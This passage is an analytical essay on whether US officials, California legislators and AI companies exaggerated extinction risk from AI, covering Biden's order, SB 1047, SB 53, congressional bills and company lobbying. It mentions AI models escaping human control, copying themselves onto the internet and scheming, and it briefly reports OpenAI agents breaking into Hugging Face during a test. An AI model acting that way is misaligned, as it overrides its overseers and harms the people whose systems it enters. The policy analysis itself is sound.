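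The executive order does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential". Its opening list of harms covers fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. The takeover scenario appears only in the clause about escaping human control and the tests for self-copying. Officials using fear of extinction to obtain powers would probably have mentioned extinction in the order that gave them those powers.

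That omission is not conclusive, because a lawyer drafting an order under a defence statute would prefer to cite bioweapons and cyberattacks. The order still partly fits the idea of securitization, which scholars have looked for in other American policy texts. Biden could not have used the Defense Production Act to deal with biased hiring software. But he used it to obtain information, which is modest for an exceptional measure under that law.

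The text of the order gives little support to Andreessen's charge that the government favoured a few companies. Biden promised a market open to small developers and told agencies to stop dominant firms from using their control of chips, computing power and data against competitors. He also ordered a pilot programme to share computing resources with researchers. Such promises are easy to make, and he could only encourage the Federal Trade Commission, an independent agency, to act on them. The order's reporting threshold is better evidence against the charge, because it exempted almost every start-up from reporting.

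Biden ordered a public consultation and a report on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Commerce Department delivered the report in July 2024, about two months after Andreessen's meetings, and advised the government to monitor such models but not to restrict them yet. This advice is hard to reconcile with a settled plan to abolish them, unless the White House meant to overrule the department after the election.

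One provision does support Andreessen's case. Biden told the Secretary of Homeland Security to study models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction, and to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of them. Andreessen feared just this kind of control over publication, and a reporting duty could have been the first step towards it. The order may also be mild partly because a president cannot set up a general licensing system for AI without Congress.

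Cruz exaggerated what the order did. He told RAND that officials could now monitor all companies developing, "or even considering developing", an AI model, but the reporting duty covered only potential dual-use models and, for the time being, only those above the threshold. He also described a plan to determine what Americans could see and share, but the order's section on AI-generated content deals with labelling and detecting it, and with preventing sexual images of children and of real people who have not consented.

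### Who paid the advisers

Cruz had better evidence about who helped to write the order, much of it from Brendan Bordelon's reporting at Politico. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, was about Open Philanthropy, a foundation that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna fund. The foundation was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service, and had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group.

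Current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and for two congressional committees. Others worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to the majority leader on AI legislation, although Young's fellow worked mainly on biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

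Politico also documented the foundation's links to the companies. The foundation had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and the foundation's senior officer for AI policy sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement "a conflict of interest". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would push for licences that only the largest companies could manage. People who had worked on Biden's AI policy did not all share the fears of an AI catastrophe. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said the talk of cataclysm bordered on "fearmongering".

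Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the institute did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or steer them to particular offices. Politico had found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Several congressional offices said that fellows worked under senior staff or that the senator made the decisions. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that money motivated anyone involved and said that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and give smaller developers an advantage. His argument fits Biden's order, with its high threshold, better than it fits a licensing system, where the cost of compliance could keep a newcomer from reaching the frontier.

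In December Bordelon reported that the RAND Corporation, one of the oldest American think tanks, had helped draft the order. Matheny had become its chief executive after leaving the White House in 2022. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, to spend at Matheny's discretion. In September he joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Open Philanthropy later gave RAND another $2.5 million on similar terms.

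According to a summary by Best of AI, Bordelon relied on an AI researcher's account and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. In Cruz's retelling, RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, which contains the reporting duty. Cruz also matched provisions of the order to all six recommendations in Senate testimony by Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist. A RAND spokesman said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. The researcher quoted by Liberty Nation objected that going beyond technical help to supply the first recommendations made RAND "an influence operation". RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but Cruz says Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed it. Both statements can be true if Matheny's staff did the drafting.

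Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, asked Bordelon whether the movement was altruistic or just industry lobbying in a new guise. Bordelon, who had obtained the recording, didn't think it was one or the other. He said even critics thought most of those involved were "true believers". He also offered a less flattering explanation of the money, that people at the top AI companies were promoting distant dangers as "a deliberate distraction" from privacy, bias and copyright, but he gave no document to support it.

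Matheny's belief predates the interest. He published an article on reducing the risk of human extinction in 2007, eight years before OpenAI existed. Alstott's private position also matches his public one. In April 2023 he emailed a licensing plan to members of a network of policy groups, saying he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan was not final. Alstott can fairly be criticised for circulating a proposal on the scale of a bill this way, but it was meant to reduce the danger he described to a Senate subcommittee that September. Biden's order did not include the licences.

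The money could still have distorted the debate without anyone lying. A donor who fears catastrophe will naturally pay for the posts of researchers who fear it too, so officials in Washington hear the warning more often than they otherwise would. Bordelon said the funding also made policy experts reluctant to go on record criticising the focus on extinction. A senator who heard the same warning from a fellow in his office, from RAND and from CSET, which had received $97 million from the foundation, might think three institutions had reached it independently. Their agreement is much weaker evidence than that, even though CSET says it controls its own research and some of its staff concentrate on present harms.

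To show deception, an accuser would need evidence such as a grant that depended on a conclusion the researcher privately rejected. Bordelon's reporting documents funding for people who believed what they said, and conflicts of interest that the institutions should have disclosed more clearly.

### The Gladstone report

The government did pay for one study that openly raised the possibility of extinction. In late 2022 the State Department gave Gladstone AI, a four-person company that provided officials with technical briefings on AI, a $250,000 contract to study AI's risks to national security. Over more than a year, Jeremie Harris, Edouard Harris and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, talked to more than 200 people for the study, including government staff, outside experts and employees of leading AI companies. They published their report in March 2024 and warned that the most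 advanced systems could, in the worst case, pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species". They expected the danger to come from weapons made with AI or from a loss of control over the systems.

Gladstone's proposals went far beyond Biden's order. Gladstone wanted Congress to make it illegal to train a model above a certain amount of computation, and a new federal agency would set the limit. Below that limit, developers of powerful models would need the government's permission. Gladstone also urged the government to consider making it illegal to publish the weights of such models, possibly with prison sentences for offenders, and to tighten controls on AI chips. These proposals are the closest match in the public record to the regime that Andreessen says officials described to him two months later.

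The report was not government policy, though. It carried a notice at the front that its contents did not reflect the views of the State Department or the United States government, and the department repeated this to the press. Such disclaimers are routine, but the administration's actions supported this one. The administration kept restricting chip exports, as it had before the report, and did not ask Congress for the ban on training or for prison sentences.

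Gladstone stood to gain from its recommendation that the government spend heavily on educating officials about AI, because it sold briefings to officials. By the time the study was published, Beall had left to start a political action committee that aimed to make AI safety an issue in the 2024 election. But the department ordered the study around the time ChatGPT appeared, before extinction warnings had much political value.

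Gladstone also asked technical staff at AI companies for their private estimates of the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. The answers ranged from 4% to 20%, and the year passed without such an incident. Gladstone, which chose whom to ask, admitted that the estimates were informal and probably biased. They were poor forecasts, but they suggest that some employees were at least as frightened in private as their employers sounded in public. If the companies had invented the danger, one would expect their employees to be less frightened in private.

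### Revocation

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. He did so through an executive order that cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda at once. The US Code's note on the AI order, which CustomsMobile reproduces, lists the revocation as item (ggg), the fifty-ninth of the 78.

The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule in September 2024 but never completed it. Biden's order had lasted less than fifteen months, and Congress had not written the reporting duty into law.

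## Legislators in California and in Congress

While Biden's reporting duty was still in force, California's legislature voted to go further. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to test whether the models could cause mass deaths and to keep dangerous ones off the market. The state Senate passed an early version 32 to 1, both houses approved the final one at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. By then each side had accused the other of scaring people, and Wiener had told Fortune (2024) that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is".

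### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same number as in Biden's order, if that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered models made by retraining a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the main threshold. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but it could have adjusted the $100 million floor only for inflation.

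The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which legislators defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
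- other harms to public safety and security of comparable gravity

The legislators excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. In their findings and definitions, they mentioned weapons of mass destruction but never extinction.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining its tests for critical harm. The developer would have had to publish the protocol, with trade secrets removed, and show the attorney general the full version on request. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from 2026 it would have needed an outside audit every year. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to ask their biggest customers whether they meant to train a covered model. The bill would also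 have barred retaliation against employees who reported dangers, and it provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

### How Wiener argued for it

Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote to Wiener in August that he was addressing "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. Wiener replied in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that such risks "are not the focus of this legislation". He was worried about new pathogens and about cyberattacks that could shut down the electric grid or the banks, dangers he called catastrophic "though not necessarily existential". He argued that the largest developers had already promised the White House they would test for such dangers, and that the public should not have to rely on a voluntary promise.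 At hearings he said that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what profit pressures they would face, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

Some of his allies described the bill differently. The Assembly committee's staff opened their analysis with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of "human extinction", and the staff repeated the phrase when they praised the bill. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which gave the bill's supporters space to tell their side, describes the bill's purpose as reducing the risk of "existential catastrophes". It traces part of the bill's origin to a woman who pitched the subject to Wiener soon after learning that states had senators. One of the bill's three sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement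 of May 2023.

Some of the people behind the bill feared extinction, but Wiener presented it to the public as a law about bioweapons and power cuts. He chose the milder emphasis, which is the opposite of what officials are accused of doing. A critic could call that evasive, but it is hard to call it scaremongering. The bill's requirements make sense under either fear, since a developer that tests its models and can switch them off is better able to handle a terrorist's misuse or a model that escapes control.

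### Who was frightening whom

NetChoice (2024), a trade association for internet companies, called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical" in a joint request for a veto. It argued that nobody had yet used a general AI model to cause mass casualties, and quoted research concluding that language models pose no existential threat. The point about casualties is true but weak, because the bill was about models more powerful than any yet released. The research rebuts the claim that AI models pose an existential threat, which Wiener had disowned.

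Ng went further and questioned motives. In *The Psychology of AI Doom* he wrote that persuading lawmakers to burden developers could help someone build a business selling compliance, and he pointed to a conflict of interest involving a "prominent backer" of SB 1047. He did not name the person, but the description fits Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety. In July 2024 Hendrycks announced that he would give up his stake in the company. His willingness to give up a financial interest suggests he was sincere, though he made the announcement only after critics had noticed the conflict. Ng conceded that any one person's motives are "hard to guess".

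The bill's opponents also raised alarms. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, set up a website claiming that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development". Y Combinator organised a letter from startup founders saying that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The version of the bill then before the Assembly did require developers to certify their safety work under penalty of perjury. But in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Wiener called the jail claim "a scare tactic", since perjury means knowingly lying under oath and an honest mistake about a model is not a crime.

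Andreessen Horowitz (2024) denied fearmongering. It accepted that Wiener was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct", but argued that executives would have to swear to guesses about vague risks and might face prosecution for leaving one out. This is a reasonable objection to the bill's drafting, but a much smaller claim than the one the founders had signed. The jail claim comes closest to exaggeration of all the statements made about SB 1047, but nobody has produced a private message showing that the people who made it knew it was wrong.

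### Who wanted the bill

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, which is evidence against the claim that lawmakers write such bills for the largest companies. The same day, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but that it was not certain of this. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements "premature", and the NVCA (2024), which represents venture capital firms, also asked for a veto.

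| Who | Position | Main reason given | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | National security is a federal matter | Likely to train covered models |
| Google | Opposed | California would become a hostile place to develop AI | Likely to train covered models |
| Meta | Opposed | The bill would deter innovation and open release | Likely to train covered models; publishes its Llama models |
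| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Companies must have safety plans and be honest about them | Likely to train covered models |
| Elon Musk | Supported | Governments regulate other products that may endanger the public | Owner of the AI developer xAI |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Costs for startups and open-source developers | Invested in nearly 100 AI firms |
| Y Combinator and more than 130 founders | Opposed | Vague wording and criminal penalties | Fund or run startups |
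| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | Supported | Policymakers need to address the risks | Researchers who had signed the 2023 statement |
| Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist | Opposed | The bill would harm American innovation | Founder of an AI startup |
| Zoe Lofgren, Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress | Opposed | Companies may leave, and Congress should lead | Represent the industry's home state |

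Three of the four best-known developers opposed the bill. The fourth, Anthropic, wrote that the bill would apply to big developers such as itself while "largely exempting smaller players". Company size doesn't explain the split very well, and neither does belief in the danger. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the extinction statement, but only Amodei's company ended up in favour of the bill. OpenAI did not dispute the danger in its letter. It argued that federal agencies should handle weapons risks, and Wiener answered that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. Musk's motives for supporting the bill are unclear. He had warned about AI for years, but he was also trying to catch up with OpenAI, and a rule that slowed the leader might have suited him.

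Opponents had better arguments about small companies than the threshold suggests. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the computing power used to train models was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, which would have taken the leading developers from a tenth of the threshold to the threshold itself in about twenty months. But the bill would have covered a startup only if it too spent $100 million on computing for one model, or $10 million on retraining a covered one. The firm said early startups "routinely" spent more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was that several had raised such sums from investors, not that they had spent them on training. It also complained that retraining had no minimum cost, which was correct at the time, and the final text set a minimum of $10 million.

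The more serious worry was about startups that build on models they can download for free. Meta argued that developers would stop publishing models if they were held responsible for what other people did with them. If that had happened, small firms would have had to rent models from companies that keep theirs closed, such as OpenAI and Google. A safety law could plausibly help incumbents this way without anyone intending it. But OpenAI and Google, the two companies best placed to gain, lobbied against the bill.

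Wiener amended the bill in August in response to several parties, including Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. He dropped a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. These changes loosened the requirements for every company the bill covered, and none of them put a burden on newcomers. Anthropic got a lighter bill for itself through ordinary lobbying, which does not fit a plan to shut out competitors.

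Several supporters had less to gain. The state council of the Service Employees International Union backed the bill, as did Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI and thought advanced AI could contribute to human extinction. Former employees argued for it in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), citing the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Wiener took a political risk by defying Pelosi, whose seat in Congress he later ran for.

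### The veto and the lighter bills

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill because it covered "only the most expensive and large-scale models". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. His complaint that the bill would miss startups is nearly the reverse of the capture argument, and of Andreessen Horowitz's fear that the bill would reach them. A law that met his objection would probably have burdened more small companies than SB 1047.

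When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, he did not accuse Wiener of inventing the danger. He agreed that the state could not wait for "a major catastrophe" before acting, and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He also opened by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The veto shows that a politician can accept the warning and still side with the industry on the law. Newsom then asked a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li to develop new safeguards. Fortune (2024) noted that Li had been a vocal opponent of the bill and that her startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

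Sacramento's record gives little support to Lofgren's complaint about neglected harms. Legislators started the session with more than 50 bills on AI, and Wiener named nine that were still moving, on subjects such as deepfakes, election advertising and automated decisions. Newsom signed more than a dozen AI bills in the month before the veto. Fear did not dominate elsewhere either. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) coded the reports of 18 state committees that had studied AI and found that they stressed benefits more than risks and often discussed the risks only briefly. Committee reports are not bills, but if state politicians had been campaigning generally to raise alarm, the reports should show some sign of it.

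Li's group recommended more openness from developers, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on that advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 left out SB 1047's compulsory audits, shutdown capability, checks on cloud customers and ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, but put the main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 had set the maximum for a first violation at 10% of the cost of developing the model, which meant at least about $10 million.

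SB 53 imposed weaker duties than SB 1047, but its language was no milder. SB 1047 referred to "critical harm", while SB 53 refers to "catastrophic risk", meaning an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The possible causes it lists include a model evading the control of its developer or user. If Wiener had been using frightening language to get strong powers, he would probably have toned it down once he gave up those powers. But the language may have survived because the bill no longer imposed much on anyone.

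Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI and Meta did not endorse it beforehand but spoke well of it once it was law. Anthropic's support is a little hard to reconcile with its letter of the year before, in which it warned that transparency alone would let companies declare "very weak safety and security practices". It had listed stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes, among the elements it considered essential, and SB 53 contains few of them. The endorsement would make sense if the company settled for what could pass, or if it preferred a law that required little more than it already did.

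Two further bills moved away from direct duties on developers. State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025, proposing that state-approved private bodies certify AI models and that certified developers get a defence against some lawsuits. That defence is a concession to companies, so SB 813 fits the suspicion of industry capture better than SB 1047 did, although companies can want protection from lawsuits without anyone mentioning extinction. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that had analysed SB 1047, proposed in AB 1405 that AI auditors enrol with the state and meet standards of independence. Her bill would be as useful to people worried about biased hiring software as to those worried about pathogens.

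### Congress

Members of Congress have been blunter than Wiener. After Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in early October 2026 that people could lose control of superintelligence, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to speak up before Congress acted. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes her as saying that Congress's top priority must be to rein in the leading AI companies, pause advanced development and "ban artificial superintelligence". Her demands follow closely from her warning, since the obvious remedy for the danger of a machine beyond human control is not to build it, whatever that remedy's chances in Congress.

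Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. He then called on "the new Democratic majority" to stop the greed of "Big Tech oligarchs", pause advanced AI, ban superintelligence and halt data centre construction nationwide. The previous month, he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist, and create a new Cabinet-level agency. The ban and the pause address the danger he described. The agency would give the government considerable new power, but the ban would need some form of enforcement.

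The data centre moratorium fits the extinction warning less well. A halt might slow the largest developers by limiting their computing power for training, but they could keep training in existing centres or build new ones abroad. The halt would also stop centres meant for online shops and hospital records. Residents who oppose data centres usually complain about electricity bills and water. Sanders had called for the moratorium in December 2025, citing mainly lost jobs and the power of the billionaires who own the technology, so extinction is an additional argument for something he already wanted.

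The warning could still be sincere. Sanders had discussed AI's dangers with Hinton in public a month before he proposed the moratorium, and people with several reasons for a policy tend to use all of them. In an election year, he also had an obvious reason to connect a frightening technology with unpopular billionaires. Not everyone on his own side agreed with the warning. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, responded, "The risk isn't the software. It's the technofascists."

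Republicans have made similar demands. In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit advanced models to Department of Energy tests or pay at least $1 million a day. The senators listed loss of control and scheming by AI systems among the dangers, along with damage to civil liberties and labour markets. Testing is much better suited to loss of control and scheming than to labour markets, since no laboratory test shows how many people a model will put out of work. John Thune, now the Senate majority leader, co-sponsored a milder bill in 2023 under which companies would certify the riskiest systems themselves.

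### Ng's claim about polling

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng says that organisations are "surveying the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI", and that lobbyists and politicians then spread the results. His evidence is a large study by a British group he does not name, and he credits the AI Panic blog with finding it. He says the group tested several alarming messages and found that warnings about extinction largely failed, those about warfare and the environment worked better, and those about job losses and harm to children moved people to act.

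If taken at face value, the study would be evidence that campaigners chose which worries to emphasize, but not that they disbelieved the warnings. Ng does not quote any campaigner who admits to doubting them. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, and he criticizes those who pick whichever worry sways the public at the moment.

His finding is also a problem for the wider accusation. If warnings of extinction persuade few voters, a politician who cared only about persuading them would talk about children and jobs instead. Wiener did something like that when he kept to bioweapons and power cuts, but Ansari and Sanders were still warning of loss of control in October 2026. Either they had not seen the research, they were speaking more to activists than to the general public, or they believed their own warnings.

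Ng also wants something from politicians. In the same letter, he supports a White House proposal for Congress to override state laws that limit AI development. He also says there that big AI companies call AI dangerous in order to block free models that compete with theirs. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he describes himself as strongly in favour of open source. SB 1047 gave OpenAI and Google a good opportunity to block such models, but they opposed the bill.

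## OpenAI and Anthropic: public warnings and private lobbying

OpenAI once asked for a rule that could have held back its competitors, much as Ng suspects. On 16 May 2023, fifteen months before the company opposed SB 1047, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license powerful AI models. Two weeks later, Lazar and colleagues criticised the industry's proposed rules without naming a specific proposal, but Altman's was the obvious candidate.

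### Altman's licence

Altman wanted the agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and to revoke the licences of developers who broke its safety standards. The standards would include tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would audit the results. He added that a new law should not slow small companies, open-source projects or researchers working at a smaller scale. Six days later he repeated the exemption in *Governance of superintelligence*, a blog post he wrote with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They suggested an international inspectorate for the most capable systems, and no licences or audits for models below a high threshold.

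Even with the exemption, a licensing requirement could have helped OpenAI, which had the leading model at the time. Companies trying to catch up would eventually have needed a licence too, and most were less able to pay for compliance.

But the hearing does not fit the idea that Altman used fear of extinction to win support for the licence. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, read out a line Altman had written in 2015, calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had never told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". He did not repeat his 2015 warning about humanity's existence, although he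 signed an extinction warning two weeks later. Perhaps he thought it would sound strange in a Senate hearing. If so, he was choosing his emphasis to make the danger sound milder.

### What OpenAI asked for elsewhere

A month after the hearing, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act, citing documents he had obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests. In a seven-page paper from September 2022, OpenAI argued against treating general-purpose systems as "high-risk", a category with strict duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. OpenAI wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", though customers might use it for risky purposes. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 did not put such systems in the high-risk category and gave their makers a shorter list of duties, such as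 assessing risks and disclosing copyrighted training material. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told TIME that OpenAI had got what it asked for. OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its views and that it supported the goal of the law.

The documents show that OpenAI privately asked for lighter rules than Altman's public remarks might suggest. They are weaker evidence of what the company believed about the dangers. OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman testified, and before it released ChatGPT. The high-risk category also mainly covered uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so a person could think GPT-3 harmless and still fear a far more capable successor. The lobbying would contradict the warnings only if OpenAI had told the Commission that it thought the extreme dangers unlikely, and Perrigo did not report that.

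Altman's own remarks in Europe came closer to a contradiction. Eight days after asking the Senate to require licences for powerful AI models, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within two days. He seems to have preferred regulation of future models to regulation of the one he was selling. That preference suited OpenAI's commercial interests, but someone who thought the danger lay mostly in the future would also have it.

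By 2025 OpenAI was no longer asking for licences in the United States. In March it asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws and offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government in return. Its main argument was competition with China. When Altman testified to the Senate again in May, the Washington Post reported, he called government approval before release "disastrous" for America's lead. That summer Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state regulation of AI. On 9 September 2026, Reuters reported, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Two months earlier its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

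If OpenAI had invented the danger to obtain licences, it would presumably have kept asking for them. Instead, it asked for licences when senators of both parties wanted to regulate, and for freedom when a new president wanted to deregulate. It supported mandatory rules again after an embarrassing accident, when a national law might also have spared it from having to follow differing state laws. This is evidence that its policy demands change with political circumstances. It is weaker evidence about what Altman believes, because he might have believed his warning but stopped asking for licences if he thought they were out of reach. But in 2025 he argued against licences, and anyone who took his 2023 warning seriously can reasonably ask what had changed.

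### What the founders wrote in private

Altman's belief predates OpenAI. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced the company, he published the line that Blumenthal quoted. In a second post, that March, he called on governments to regulate superhuman machine intelligence. He hoped regulation would slow down the "bad guys" and speed up the "good guys", and he suggested that developers periodically show regulators what their systems could do. He was then president of Y Combinator, so he had some interest in how governments treated technology companies, but he had no frontier model to protect.

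The founders' emails became public because Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its charitable purpose. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a project that would "aggressively support all regulation". Altman was privately making the competition argument that AI companies now make in public, before he had an AI company to defend.

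Sutskever's email of January 2016, which OpenAI itself released, is more useful because it shows both what the founders feared and how they chose their words. He was responding to an article about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves itself so fast that nobody can intervene. He wrote that if safe AI turned out to be harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind, so OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

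A critic can call this calculated, because the founders advertised an openness that at least two of them expected to reduce. But they exaggerated their openness rather than the danger, which they took seriously enough in private to plan around.

In the emails from September 2017, written during an argument over who would control OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever also said they did not understand why Altman wanted to be chief executive so badly. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and asked how it connected to his political goals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the human-level system OpenAI was founded to build. Brockman and Sutskever worked with Altman every day and suspected him of ambition, but they did not accuse him of faking his fear of AI, and he could have been both ambitious and afraid.

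Both sides in the lawsuit chose which emails to publish. Musk had good reason to publish any message in which a founder laughed at the danger, because it would have helped show that the founders had misled him about OpenAI's purpose. The best-known emails include no such message. Its absence is moderately good evidence that the founders did not make up their fears, at least in the first years. It is much weaker evidence about 2023, when OpenAI had billions of dollars from Microsoft and its executives knew that courts and journalists might read what they wrote.

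### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has attracted the most direct form of the accusation. In October 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, based on a conference speech in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, he wrote, but people who turn on the light now find "a real and mysterious creature", not a predictable machine. He said he was deeply afraid and urged the public to press AI companies for data on jobs, mental health and unintended model behavior.

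David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser and a venture capitalist with his own interests in the industry, replied on X the next day. He wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups.

Sacks was alleging exaggeration and a motive for it. He had explained his view more fully that May on the All-In podcast, which he co-hosts. According to a transcript on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, he called job losses and a superintelligence beyond human control "legitimate things to worry about", but said that people were hyping them beyond the evidence. He saw an agenda behind Anthropic's announcements. He did not produce a statement in which Amodei or Clark gave anyone else a lower estimate of the danger, so the charge rests on the motive he alleged.

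Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing. Amodei answered a week later in a statement on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership. He said that startups were among the company's most important customers and that hurting them would make no sense. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempted smaller companies from its main requirements. His point about customers only partly answers the attack. Anthropic gains from startups that build products on its models but loses from those that build competing models, so it could still want fewer competitors.

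The claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for state legislation is hard to support, since it came late to both SB 1047 and SB 53. It did help keep the states free to legislate. In June 2025, when Republicans in Congress proposed to ban state AI laws for ten years, Amodei called the ban "too blunt" in the New York Times, as CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported. But he asked Congress for a national standard, under which developers would publish their plans for testing and reducing risks. Anthropic and its main competitors were already publishing such plans, so the rule would have required little change from them.

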